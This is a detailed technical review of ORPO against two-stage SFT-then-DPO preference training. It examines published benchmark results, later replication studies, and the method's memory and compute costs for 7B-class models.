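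A badly chosen learning rate for DPO seems more likely to explain the trend than a difference in how much larger models can gain from preference training. Larger models may answer better after SFT and so have less to gain, but that should have held ORPO back about as much as DPO. Hong and colleagues describe one DPO learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is ten times the rate the *Zephyr* team used for a 7B model. In most of their DPO runs the evaluation loss was already rising in the third epoch, a sign of overfitting, so they usually kept the checkpoint from the first or second. A lower rate might have suited the 1.3B model better. Without a search over DPO's settings, we can't conclude from the trend that ORPO overtakes a well-tuned DPO as models grow.

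### Phi-2 and Llama-2

For the larger models, Hong and colleagues replaced the reward model with AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 models as judges. These are the scores they published in March 2024, with standard errors in brackets. The scores for Meta's two Llama-2 Chat models come from the public leaderboard.

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 1.0 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | SFT | 48.37% (1.77) | 0.11% (0.06) |
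| Phi-2 (2.7B) | SFT + DPO | 50.63% (1.77) | 0.78% (0.22) |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | ORPO | 71.80% (1.59) | 6.35% (0.74) |
| Llama-2 (7B) | ORPO | 81.26% (1.37) | 9.44% (0.85) |
| Llama-2 Chat (7B) | RLHF | 71.34% (1.59) | 4.96% (0.67) |
| Llama-2 Chat (13B) | RLHF | 81.09% (1.38) | 7.70% (0.83) |

Phi-2 is the only base model above 1.3 billion parameters for which both pipelines produced a model that could be scored. On the 805 questions of version 2.0, 0.78% is about 6 wins against GPT-4 Turbo and 6.35% is about 51, a gap far too large to be chance.

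The two-stage model is a weak baseline, however. DPO raised the SFT model's score by only 2.3 points on version 1.0, not much more than the standard error of either score. On version 2.0, the SFT model won the equivalent of about one question. Either Phi-2 responds poorly to this kind of training or the baseline wasn't trained enough.

The training schedules suggest the second explanation. The baseline's supervised training covered each chosen answer only once. ORPO ran for up to ten epochs, with the NLL making up most of its loss, so the ORPO model may have had several times as much supervised training as the baseline it outperformed. Hong and colleagues don't report which epoch's checkpoint they kept, so the ORPO model could have had anywhere from zero to nine extra epochs.

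More SFT might have helped the baseline, but more epochs of DPO probably would not have, because its evaluation loss was rising by the third epoch. A fair test would give SFT the same ten epochs and checkpoint selection as ORPO, score that model, and then run DPO on it. The SFT score would show how much of ORPO's 23-point lead over SFT comes from the penalty and how much from longer training on good answers. The two-stage model might still not catch up, since the *Zephyr* team found that longer SFT made extended DPO training less useful.

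The Llama-2 comparison is even harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B with one epoch of SFT followed by three of DPO, and the resulting model's output "could not be evaluated". They take this as support for their claim that ORPO can learn both the domain and the preference quickly from limited data.

But the Llama-2 model trained only with SFT also produced unusable output, so the problem arose before DPO began and isn't evidence against adding a second stage. ORPO's penalty is also unlikely to be why ORPO avoided the problem, because at λ = 0.2 its early training is almost entirely SFT, at a slightly lower learning rate than the SFT baseline's. The obvious remaining difference is the number of epochs.

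One pass over tens of thousands of good answers normally makes a 7B model usable, so the baseline may also have been set up incorrectly, for instance in how the training text marked the end of an answer.

Without a usable baseline, the only comparison left for Llama-2 is with Meta's Chat models. ORPO scores 9.44% on AlpacaEval 2.0, nearly double the 4.96% of the Chat model of the same size and above the 13B model's score. However, Meta trained its models on different data and with other aims, including safety. The ORPO model also trained on GPT-4's ratings before a GPT-4 model judged it, an advantage Meta's models lacked. The result usefully shows that a developer with 61,000 machine-rated pairs could beat an official chat model on this benchmark in 2024, but DPO on the same pairs might have done so too.

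### Mistral-ORPO and Zephyr

The best-known ORPO models are two versions of Mistral 7B. KAIST AI's *Mistral-ORPO-⍺ (7B)* describes a model trained only on the binarised UltraFeedback data that the *Zephyr* team prepared, and its *Mistral-ORPO-β (7B)* describes one trained only on Argilla's cleaned version of that data. The rest of the training configuration is the same. KAIST AI later added a third model, Mistral-ORPO-Capybara-7k, to the collection but lists no scores for it in the method's repository.

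Hong and colleagues compare their ORPO models with Zephyr β, a Mistral 7B model trained with SFT and then DPO. The first IFEval score in the table is the percentage of prompts in which the model followed every instruction, under a strict check. The second is the percentage of individual instructions it followed, under a looser check that allows small differences in formatting.

| Benchmark | Zephyr β | Mistral-ORPO-α | Mistral-ORPO-β |
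|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1.0 | 90.60% | 87.92% | 91.41% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 10.99% | 11.33% | 12.20% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.34 | 7.23 | 7.32 |
| IFEval, whole prompts, strict | 42.3% | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| IFEval, single instructions, loose | 57.7% | 61.6% | 66.2% |

Of the ORPO models, α is the fairest to compare with Zephyr β, because both were trained on the same preference data. α leads by 0.34 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, where each score has a standard error of nearly one point. It trails by 2.7 points on AlpacaEval 1.0 and by 0.11 on MT-Bench. These three benchmarks give no reason to prefer either model.

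The β model does a little better than Zephyr on both versions of AlpacaEval, and the preprint's abstract leads with its score of 12.20%. These scores are somewhat noisy. bartowski's *Llamacpp Quantizations of mistral-orpo-beta*, a page offering compressed copies of the model, reports that the public leaderboard listed it at 12.57%. The two figures differ by 0.37 points, slightly more than α's lead over Zephyr.

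The cleaning also matters more than the method in this comparison. Only the data changed between α and β, and scores rose by 3.5 points on AlpacaEval 1.0, 0.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, 0.09 on MT-Bench and 4.6 on the looser IFEval measure. The gain on AlpacaEval 2.0 is more than twice α's lead over Zephyr. The comparison includes no DPO model trained on the cleaned data, so we can't use β's scores to rank ORPO against DPO. They are better evidence that a developer with a fixed budget should look at the quality of the pairs before the choice of loss.

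The MT-Bench ranking also depends on the judge. With GPT-4 as the judge, Zephyr β is marginally ahead of both ORPO models. Hong reports in *Reference-free Monolitic Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO)* that with Gemini Pro as the judge, Mistral-ORPO scored 7.60, Zephyr β 7.40, Claude v1 7.36 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 7.23. Under either judge, the ORPO models kept pace with Zephyr on this multi-turn test although they had trained only on single-turn conversations. Mistral-ORPO-β was weak in code and maths but comparable to GPT-3.5 Turbo in the categories that call for descriptive writing.

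Long answers don't seem to have inflated the AlpacaEval scores. KAIST AI reports a length-controlled win rate of 14.7% for the β model, higher than its raw score, as one would expect if its answers tended to be short. In one of the preprint's samples, for example, the prompt asked for a brief description of the children's book *Matilda*. GPT-4 wrote four paragraphs and the ORPO model wrote one, and the judge preferred GPT-4's answer. An appendix also lists instructions asking for short or long answers, apparently for a test of verbosity, but the preprint gives no results from that test.

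ORPO's strongest result is on IFEval, which uses no judge model. The α model followed every instruction in 50.1% of prompts, against 42.3% for Zephyr β, which was trained on the same preference data. On this strict measure, the β model matched the much larger Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct (52.9% against 52.1%), though it was behind on the looser one. However, Hong's post takes the scores of Zephyr and the other rivals from a tweet, while KAIST measured its own models with a public test suite and the models' chat format. Prompt formatting can shift scores on a test like this, so running all the models through one setup would be a useful check.

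### Data and training time

Zephyr had also trained on much more text. Hong's post puts the total at 270,000 conversations, against 61,000 for the ORPO models, and this is a real point in ORPO's favour. A model of about the same quality came from less than a quarter of the data and with no separate SFT set. (The preprint says that Zephyr's SFT stage used 20,000 conversations from UltraChat. The *Zephyr* team's own figure is about 200,000, so this is probably a missing zero.)

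The comparison can't show whether Zephyr needed all that data, because Hong and colleagues trained a two-stage Phi-2 on UltraFeedback alone but didn't do the same with Mistral. If they had, and the two-stage Mistral had done clearly worse than α, that would have been the most direct evidence in the preprint that one training run works better than two on a good 7B model.

The sizes of the datasets also don't show how much training each model received, and the preprint is inconsistent about this for ORPO. According to a caption, the Mistral models were trained for one epoch, but the appendix on training settings gives ten epochs for ORPO and mentions choosing the best checkpoint only for the OPT models, Phi-2 and Llama-2. If ten is right, the Mistral run went through about 610,000 pairs. The *Zephyr* team's best recipe, with one epoch of SFT and three of DPO, went through about 200,000 conversations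 and 190,000 pairs. If the caption is right, ORPO needed remarkably little training, and the case for it is much stronger. Anyone who wants to reproduce the models would need to know which is correct.

### Limits that the authors concede

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they compared ORPO with only a few other methods. These were SFT, PPO and DPO. Their review of earlier work also discusses identity preference optimization (IPO), which is designed to overfit less than DPO, and Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which can learn from single rated answers, but they did not compare ORPO with either. They leave models above 7B parameters to future work, along with training data from more domains and of different quality.

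The limit on model size matters most for the trend in the OPT results. The claim that ORPO improves relative to DPO as models grow would be most useful for models that are expensive to train, but the largest model with a working two-stage baseline was Phi-2, at 2.7 billion parameters.

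## Later comparisons by other researchers

ORPO's main claim is that one run from a pretrained model can replace SFT followed by DPO. Testing this requires comparing ORPO started from a pretrained model with a well-tuned two-stage run. Several later studies instead start ORPO from a model that has already been through SFT, so they measure how well ORPO works as a second stage and don't test the main claim.

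### ORPO as a baseline for SimPO

Meng and colleagues published SimPO in May 2024, two months after ORPO, and compared it with eight other preference losses, including ORPO. They noted that ORPO can train without SFT, but they started it from the same SFT models as the other methods, both to keep the comparison fair and because ORPO scored better that way than from pretrained models. They did not report the scores from pretrained models.

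Their experiments had four settings. In two, they ran SFT on pretrained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and then trained on UltraFeedback pairs. In the other two, they started from the chat models that Mistral and Meta had released and sampled five answers from each model to every UltraFeedback prompt. The answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest formed the pair.

Each cell below gives the scores before preference training, after ORPO and after DPO. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers to 500 technical questions with those of an older GPT-4.

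| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B + SFT | 8.4 / 14.7 / 15.1 | 1.3 / 7.0 / 10.4 | 28.1 / 42.2 / 21.8 |
| Llama 3 8B + SFT | 6.2 / 12.2 / 18.2 | 3.3 / 10.8 / 15.9 | 46.3 / 50.0 / 38.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1 / 24.5 / 26.8 | 12.6 / 20.8 / 16.3 | 40.5 / 36.9 / 40.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0 / 28.5 / 40.3 | 22.3 / 25.8 / 32.6 | 68.7 / 64.6 / 49.8 |

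DPO has the higher AlpacaEval score in every row, by 0.4 to 11.8 points. The standard deviations are about one point, so the methods are about equal on Mistral 7B and far apart on both Llama models. DPO also scores higher on Arena-Hard, except on Mistral 7B Instruct, where ORPO leads by 4.5 points and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.

ORPO does better on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, beating DPO by 11 to 20 points in three of the four settings. Meng and colleagues suspect that the supervised term in ORPO's loss preserves the model's ability. When they later added an SFT loss to SimPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct, the GSM8K score rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, which supports their explanation. The protection is only partial, since both Instruct models still lost about four points with ORPO.

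The ORPO scores in the Mistral 7B row may come from a model that had no separate SFT stage. They are 14.7% length-controlled, 12.2% raw and 7.3 on MT-Bench. After rounding, these match the 14.7%, 12.20% and 7.32 that KAIST AI published for Mistral-ORPO-β, which started from pretrained Mistral. ORPO's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, is also unusually high in this setting, at 63.2% against 60.1% for the SFT model and at most 60.9% for any other method. In the other three settings, ORPO's MMLU score stays within 0.7 points of its starting model's.

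The match could be chance, but it seems more likely that Meng and colleagues scored KAIST's public model here instead of training their own. If so, the row does test single-stage training, and ORPO did well. It would be level with a tuned two-stage pipeline on AlpacaEval, 3.4 points behind on Arena-Hard and far ahead on GSM8K, though it would have had the advantage of cleaner preference pairs.

For ORPO, Meng and colleagues tried λ at 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 and learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶, and settled on one epoch for all methods. Hong and colleagues had trained at 8 × 10⁻⁶ for up to ten epochs. A pretrained model would learn little from a single epoch at the lower rates. If the runs that started from pretrained models used the same range of rates, their lower scores are weak evidence against ORPO.

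### Reddit summaries with and without SFT

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, ran ORPO both with and without a separate SFT stage, so their study tests the single-stage claim directly. They started from the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Their main question was how well preference training in one domain carries over to another. They used three tasks:

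- summarising, from Reddit posts to news articles
- answering forum questions, from engineering to cooking
- responding safely to harmful requests, from cybercrime to violence and physical harm

For summaries and forum answers, GPT-5-nano chose between the model's text and a reference from the dataset, and the win rate is the share of comparisons in which it chose the model's text. The safety score is the share of answers that OpenAI's moderation service did not flag. Karouzos and colleagues trained with LoRA, which keeps the model's weights fixed and learns small additions to them. They used λ = 0.1 for ORPO, β = 0.1 for DPO, and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ for both. They trained for one epoch, or four for safety.

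The table gives the win rates of Llama-3.1-8B on summaries. All the training here used only Reddit data, with about 92,000 preference pairs.

| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97% | 15.96% |
| SFT | 59.57% | 36.07% |
| ORPO without SFT | about 64.2% | 47.60% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 60.96% | 35.30% |
| DPO without SFT | 85.17% | 38.29% |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87% | 58.09% |

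The Reddit score for ORPO without SFT is the news score plus the reported gap of 16.62 points between the two domains. That gap appears to belong to the run without SFT. Even if the two ORPO rows were swapped, ORPO would score between 61% and 64% on Reddit posts, far below either DPO run.

The most important comparison for the single-stage claim is between ORPO without SFT and SFT followed by DPO, which scored 26 points higher on Reddit posts and 10 points higher on news. However, ORPO scored lower in both domains when it followed a separate SFT stage. This supports Hong and colleagues' claim that ORPO doesn't need SFT first, and contradicts what Meng and colleagues found. The weakness here is in ORPO's preference training, since ORPO after SFT scored within 1.4 points of SFT alone on Reddit posts.

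A small λ is an obvious explanation, since Hong and colleagues' Mistral run at λ = 0.1 also behaved much like SFT. A model that mostly imitates the chosen summaries should win about as often as those summaries would, whereas DPO can do better. Some of DPO's lead may also come from length, since the win rates are not corrected for it and DPO produced much longer answers than ORPO in the *GDPO* experiment.

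DPO's 85% without SFT is surprising, given how badly the *Zephyr* team's DPO-only model did. Summarising a post is a narrower task than chatting, and a pretrained model may already do it fairly well. But on the other model, OLMo-3-7B, DPO without SFT won only 41.1% of comparisons on Reddit posts, about the same as the untrained model's 41.8%. After SFT on a mixture of Reddit and news data, DPO won 87.8%.

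DPO's advantage over ORPO also depends on how well the SFT data fits the preference pairs. When Karouzos and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B SFT on news summaries and then preference training on Reddit pairs, the two methods performed about equally. DPO scored 67.8% on Reddit posts and 56.8% on news, and ORPO scored 65.0% and 57.1%. An extra round of SFT on Reddit data before DPO raised DPO's scores to 91.9% and 65.6%.

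### Synthetic pairs, safety and diversity

Karouzos and colleagues also built preference pairs, using a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to write the chosen answer to each prompt and the dataset's original answer as the rejected one. In a sample of the news pairs, GPT-5-nano chose the larger model's summary over the original 96.5% of the time.

With these pairs, both stages used the same news data. On news articles, SFT alone won 83.4% of comparisons, SFT then ORPO won 82.4%, and SFT then DPO won 78.5%. With a tenth of the data, ORPO scored 82.6% and DPO 77.1%. ORPO beat DPO, but neither improved on SFT alone. This fits Yin and colleagues' view that DPO may make a model worse when the chosen answers are already very good.

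The clearest example of such harm is in the safety results. After SFT on synthetic safety data, OLMo-3-7B answered 99.78% of cybercrime prompts and 95.64% of violence prompts safely. DPO on the same data reduced these scores to 74.52% and 63.14%, while ORPO kept both above 95%, probably because its NLL term, which DPO lacks, protected the safe answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, both DPO and ORPO kept safety scores above 95%.

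With human-labelled safety pairs, results were mixed:

- On OLMo-3-7B without SFT, ORPO scored about 47% on cybercrime and 43% on violence, against 55% and 58% for DPO. The untrained model had scored 36% and 48%, so ORPO appears to have made it less safe on violence.
- On Llama-3.1-8B, after SFT on both domains, ORPO scored 53% and 47%, against about 42% and 43% for DPO.

The labels in this dataset record which of two answers is safer, so the chosen answer may still be harmful. ORPO's supervised term trains the model to reproduce chosen answers, including harmful ones, which could explain the poor result on OLMo-3-7B.

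The methods differed less on forum questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, after SFT on engineering answers, ORPO won 54.1% of comparisons on engineering and 58.3% on cooking, while DPO won 60.7% and 61.5%. The untrained model won 54.6% and 61.4%, so ORPO did not improve on it. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 62% to 80% of these questions and with each other on 69% to 77%, so differences of a few points mean little.

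Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 news articles and calculated a diversity score, defined as one minus the average cosine similarity of the summaries' embeddings. After SFT and preference training on Reddit data, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.32 with ORPO and 0.24 with DPO, compared with 0.46 for SFT alone. This agrees with *GDPO*, which also found ORPO more diverse than DPO, but contradicts Hong and colleagues' own same-prompt results. ORPO still lost much of the SFT model's diversity and barely improved its win rate. Part of that drop in diversity may come from the extra pass over similar summaries, because ORPO's loss includes the SFT loss. With synthetic data, both methods scored below 0.1, as the models copied the larger model's stock phrases.

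### Pretrained Gemma and Mistral models

Alfano and colleagues also started ORPO from pretrained models, this time for chat. They trained Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on sets of about 7,000 preference pairs from Argilla. ORPO and the two-stage pipeline each ran for four epochs, with the pipeline using three for SFT and then one for DPO. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judged the models' answers to the AlpacaEval questions against GPT-4's. Because the judge was different, these scores aren't comparable with the other studies' AlpacaEval results.

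The table gives raw win rates, with length-controlled win rates in brackets. The last column shows results for temporally-aware mirror preference optimization (TA-MPO), Alfano and colleagues' loss, which shifts weight from SFT to preference training during a single run.

| Model and pairs | ORPO | SFT, then DPO | TA-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, DPO-Mix | 27.4% (21.5%) | 30.7% (31.0%) | 35.4% (29.1%) |
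| Gemma 7B, Capybara | 28.2% (24.2%) | 37.9% (32.8%) | 39.4% (33.8%) |
| Mistral 7B, DPO-Mix | 28.0% (21.1%) | 32.8% (29.5%) | 41.6% (30.6%) |

SFT followed by DPO beat ORPO in all three cases, by 8 to 10 points on length-controlled scores. Those scores have standard errors of about 0.3 points, so noise in the judging can't explain the difference. The two-stage runs also didn't have more training data or make more passes over it. On this evidence, ORPO doesn't match SFT followed by DPO when the preference set is small.

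TA-MPO's results suggest that training in a single run isn't the problem. The best version gives the preference term a weight of σ(20(t − 0.75)), where t is the share of training completed. The weight is still under 1% halfway through the run, reaches 50% at three quarters, and ends at about 99%. The model first learns to answer and then learns to prefer good answers, as in a two-stage pipeline, but without a reference model or a second run. TA-MPO had the highest raw win rate in every row and beat DPO on the length-controlled measure in two of the three rows. Alfano and colleagues tested their own method and tried three weight schedules, so independent replication would be useful.

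### Simulated control tasks

Chat benchmarks depend on a judge, so Alfano and colleagues also compared the losses in a physics simulator, where a program calculates the true reward. They took an agent trained to make a four-legged "ant" walk and gave it the task of walking without one leg. A second agent that had already learned to do this earned a reward of about 3,900, compared with 1,700 for the original agent. The preference data consisted of 1,280 pairs of recorded walks.

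This is another direct test of single-stage training, with the agent's earlier training standing in for pretraining. ORPO ran for 12 epochs, and the two-stage pipeline ran for 10 of SFT and 2 of DPO. Alfano and colleagues tuned each method on each dataset, then trained 25 agents with the best settings. The table gives average rewards.

| Preference data | SFT only | ORPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
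| Each pair has one walk from each agent | 3,287 | 3,087 | 3,528 |
| Each walk comes from a random agent | 2,344 | 2,500 | 2,766 |
| First dataset, 10% of labels flipped | 2,733 | 2,841 | 3,082 |
| First dataset, 30% of labels flipped | 2,049 | 1,953 | 1,519 |

DPO scores highest on the first three datasets, although ORPO's average on the first has a standard error of 322 and could plausibly match DPO's. With 30% of the labels flipped, DPO falls well behind both other methods. Its loss consists only of the comparison, so a wrong label trains the agent in the wrong direction. ORPO's supervised term also trains on the wrong walk in those pairs, but it can still learn from the correctly labeled majority. ORPO scores within about 200 points of SFT on every dataset, so its supervised term probably explains both its robustness to noise and its failure to keep up with DPO on cleaner labels.

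An agent controlling a simulated ant is very different from a language model, and Alfano and colleagues found that some losses they had discovered in the simulator did poorly on language models.

### Mathematics from an instruction-tuned model

Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, used ORPO as a second stage. All their runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is already instruction-tuned, so the paper doesn't test the claim that ORPO needs only one stage. They used four sampling methods, each producing five solutions to every maths problem, and kept the problems that the model got right two or three times out of five. A reward model then paired the best correct solution with the most convincing wrong one. This left 1,100 to 1,600 pairs per method.

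They trained for five epochs and reported both the best epoch and the average. The average is the safer figure, because choosing the best epoch by its test score favours methods whose results vary more from epoch to epoch. The table gives the range of average accuracy across the four sampling methods. The starting model scored 76.1% on GSM8K and 48.2% on MATH-500.

| Loss | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
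| SFT | 73.7–76.6% | 47.6–49.0% |
| ORPO | 76.5–77.9% | 48.2–49.7% |
| DPO | 74.5–79.3% | 42.8–50.2% |
| SimPO | 53.0–81.5% | 24.2–49.6% |

Dokmeci and colleagues found that ORPO improved the model a little with every kind of data. DPO and SimPO reached higher scores with the best data, in which the model had first listed several approaches to a problem and then solved it with each. With the worst data, both scored below the starting model, SimPO far below it. They also found that ORPO's recommended learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶, which comes from runs that started with pretrained models, was too high and significantly degraded the model.

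Hong, Liu and colleagues also started from a trained model in their experiment on shortening chains of thought, and ORPO again made the smaller change, shortening answers less than DPO did.

### Starting point, λ, data and model size

The starting point doesn't explain why ORPO trails DPO. ORPO did worse when training started from a pretrained model in Alfano and colleagues' chat runs, from an SFT model in both of Meng and colleagues' Llama comparisons, and from either kind of model in the summarisation study. The only result where ORPO plausibly tied DPO from a pretrained model is the Mistral row that may be for KAIST's model.

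The weight of the penalty explains more. Karouzos and colleagues used λ = 0.1 and didn't try other values. Alfano and colleagues report a β of 0.05 for their language-model runs. β is TRL's name for λ, so their ORPO runs may have had only half the usual weight. When they combined the SFT loss with a full-weight SimPO loss in one run, Gemma 7B reached length-controlled win rates of 26.6% and 28.3%, against ORPO's 21.5% and 24.2%. So a heavier preference term probably helps a single run. But Meng and colleagues tried λ up to 2.0, and ORPO still trailed DPO by 6 and 12 points on the Llama models. TA-MPO's scores suggest that the timing of the preference term matters too.

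ORPO compares well with other methods when the chosen answers are worth copying, as with the 70-billion-parameter model's summaries, or when many labels are wrong. It helps less when the chosen answers come from the model being trained, because the NLL then teaches the model little. More accurate labels don't remove that disadvantage. When Meng and colleagues relabelled the Llama 3 8B Instruct pairs with a stronger reward model, ORPO's length-controlled score rose from 28.5% to 38.1% and DPO's from 40.3% to 48.2%, so the gap narrowed only from 11.8 points to 10.1.

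Model size is the hardest factor to judge, because every model in these comparisons has 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Hong and colleagues' tests on the OPT models, ORPO's win rate over DPO grew with size. If that trend continued, ORPO would have a clear lead at this scale, but most of the later results favor DPO. So it is more likely that the two-stage baseline at 1.3 billion parameters was badly tuned than that ORPO overtakes DPO as models grow.

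## Savings in memory and compute, and use in open models

Even where SFT followed by DPO gives better answers, ORPO could be the better choice for a developer with little hardware. DPO holds two models in memory, the one being trained and a frozen reference model, and runs each on both answers in a pair, for four forward passes. ORPO needs one model and two passes. Hong and colleagues conclude that ORPO uses less memory and computation, but their argument is theoretical. They name their hardware (four Nvidia A100 GPUs for the 7B models, two for Phi-2) but don't report training times or memory use, so readers have to work out the size of the saving themselves.

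### Memory for a 7B model

In 16-bit precision a parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB, and a frozen copy used as the reference model takes another 14 GB. For every parameter being trained, the trainer also stores a gradient and the two running averages that AdamW uses to set the size of each step. If these are also 16-bit, training takes 70 GB with a reference model and 56 GB without one, so ORPO, which doesn't need one, saves a fifth of the memory. Many trainers keep the running averages in 32-bit precision, which raises the totals to 98 and 84 GB and reduces the saving to a seventh.

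ORPO and DPO also store activations, the intermediate results needed to compute gradients. ORPO saves no memory here, because it trains on both answers, as DPO does. Longer texts and larger batches increase the memory used for activations, so the reference model accounts for a smaller share of the total.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a popular version of the claim, "50% less memory!" This is true of the weights alone, which take 14 GB instead of 28 GB. It is also nearly true of training with LoRA. The adapter, the small set of added weights that LoRA trains, has about 40 million parameters for a typical 7B model. It needs well under 1 GB, even with its gradients and running averages, so the frozen copy makes up about half of the total.

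With LoRA, though, DPO doesn't need a separate copy of the reference model. The original weights never change, so the trainer can switch the adapter off, run the reference passes and switch it back on. A developer who also used LoRA for SFT has to merge that first adapter into the weights before DPO starts. Otherwise, switching off the new adapter would bring back the pretrained model instead of the SFT model.

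The other way to avoid the copy is to run the reference model over the dataset once, before training, and store the results. DPO's loss needs only two numbers from the reference model for each pair, the summed log-probabilities of the two answers. For the 61,000 pairs of UltraFeedback, that is about half a megabyte. A DPO recipe for Llama 3 8B in AWS's *HF Llama3.1/Llama3-8B Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO)* supports only this method. It suits a fixed dataset, because the developer must load the reference model again to score any pairs added during training.

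The table gives the memory for a 7B model in 16-bit precision, leaving out activations.

| Training | ORPO | DPO with a frozen copy | DPO without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 56 GB | 70 GB | 56 GB |
| LoRA | 15 GB | 29 GB | 15 GB |

The frozen copy hardly matters for small models. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) describes a DPO run on OPT-350M that needed LoRA to be feasible on a GPU in Google Colab, a cloud notebook service. Even with LoRA, limited memory and GPU time restricted DPO to one epoch, compared with two for SFT. A frozen copy of that model takes only 1.4 GB in 32-bit precision, so ORPO would probably have faced much the same limits.

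### Computation per pair and per run

ORPO runs half as many forward passes as DPO but saves only about a quarter of the computation, because both methods need the same backward pass for the model in training. A backward pass takes about twice as much work as a forward pass. If a forward pass over a prompt and one answer takes 1 unit of work, ORPO needs 2 units forward and 4 backward for each preference pair, or 6 in total. DPO needs 8, because it also runs both answers through a frozen reference model. Some trainers, including TRL's ORPO trainer by default, save memory by recomputing activations during the backward pass. The totals are then 8 and 10, and ORPO saves about a fifth.

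Skipping the SFT stage saves more compute. SFT takes 3 units for each chosen answer, so one epoch of SFT and one of DPO take 11 units per pair, compared with 6 for one epoch of ORPO. But ORPO's advantage depends on how many epochs it needs. The next table applies the same compute figures to several schedules, assuming every stage uses the same pairs and all answers have the same length.

| Schedule | Units per pair |
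|---|---|
| ORPO, 1 epoch | 6 |
| SFT, 1 epoch, then DPO, 1 epoch | 11 |
| SFT, 1 epoch, then DPO, 3 epochs, with stored reference results | 23 |
| SFT, 1 epoch, then DPO, 3 epochs | 27 |
| ORPO, 10 epochs | 60 |

Hong and colleagues ran their baselines for one epoch of SFT and three of DPO, and they report ten epochs for ORPO. At those settings, ORPO used more than twice as much compute as the two-stage pipeline, although it was meant to use less. The two would use equal compute if ORPO ran for four and a half epochs, or a little under four if the DPO trainer stores the reference model's results. Their preprint is inconsistent about whether the Mistral models were trained for one epoch or ten. With one epoch, ORPO would use less than a quarter of the compute of this two-stage schedule, and with ten, more than double.

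A hyperparameter search also narrows the gap, since one SFT model can serve every DPO run. Trying four values of β in DPO for one epoch each, with stored reference results, takes 29 units per pair, including SFT. Trying four values of λ in ORPO takes 24. ORPO's saving falls from 45% for a single run to 17% for the search.

### Labonne's Llama 3 guide

In April 2024, a month after the ORPO preprint, Maxime Labonne published a tutorial on tuning Llama 3 8B, *Fine-tune Llama 3 with ORPO*, on Hugging Face's site. By then, the open-source training tools TRL, Axolotl and LLaMA-Factory supported the method. Hugging Face credits TRL's ORPO trainer to Kashif Rasul, Lewis Tunstall and Alvaro Bartolome. Rasul and Tunstall had also worked on *Zephyr*, a well-known two-stage recipe.

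Labonne started from the pretrained model, so his run tests one-stage training. He loaded the weights in 4-bit precision, which shrinks them to about 4 GB, and trained a LoRA adapter with about 42 million parameters, half a percent of the model's total. This combination, called QLoRA, lets people tune an 8B model on one modest GPU. With QLoRA, ORPO saves no memory on weights compared with DPO, because DPO can use the frozen weights as its reference model.

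The preference data came from orpo-dpo-mix-40k, which Labonne had assembled from seven public sets. For four of them he kept only pairs whose chosen answer had a high rating.

| Source | Lowest rating of a chosen answer | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, cleaned by Argilla | 5 | 22,799 |
| PRM DPO pairs | none given | 7,958 |
| Capybara | 5 | 2,882 |
| Intel Orca, without GSM8K questions | 9 | 2,299 |
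| Math preferences | 9 | 2,181 |
| Truthy DPO | none given | 1,016 |
| Toxic DPO | none given | 541 |

The filter makes particular sense for ORPO. A pair with a mediocre chosen answer and a terrible rejected one is still useful for DPO, but ORPO would also train the model to write the mediocre answer.

For the tutorial, Labonne trained on only 1,000 of the pairs, for one epoch at λ = 0.1. This took about two hours on an Nvidia L4, a relatively cheap data-centre GPU, and used about 20 GB of its memory. He chose the batch size and text length to fill the GPU, so training could use less. At the same speed, one epoch on the full dataset would take about 80 hours, and the three to five epochs he considers ideal would take ten to seventeen days.

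The small run taught the model little about preferences. Labonne reports that the loss fell, but the average margin between chosen and rejected answers ended only slightly above zero, and the model ranked the pairs correctly only slightly more than half the time. The guide's learning rate is also worth checking. Labonne uses 8 × 10⁻⁶, as Hong and colleagues did, but suggests "increasing it" to about 1 × 10⁻⁶ for a serious run, which would cut it to about an eighth.

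### Scores of the community models

Labonne later trained on the dataset for a full epoch and published the result as *OrpoLlama-3-8B*. He tested both versions on four groups of tasks: AGIEval (questions from human exams), GPT4All (mostly common-sense questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) and Bigbench (varied reasoning problems).

| Model | Average | AGIEval | GPT4All | TruthfulQA | Bigbench |
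|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (Meta) | 51.34 | 41.22 | 69.86 | 51.65 | 42.64 |
| OrpoLlama-3-8B, full epoch | 48.63 | 34.17 | 70.59 | 52.39 | 37.36 |
| OrpoLlama-3-8B, 1,000 pairs | 46.76 | 31.56 | 70.19 | 48.11 | 37.17 |
| Llama 3 8B, pretrained | 45.42 | 31.10 | 69.95 | 43.91 | 36.70 |

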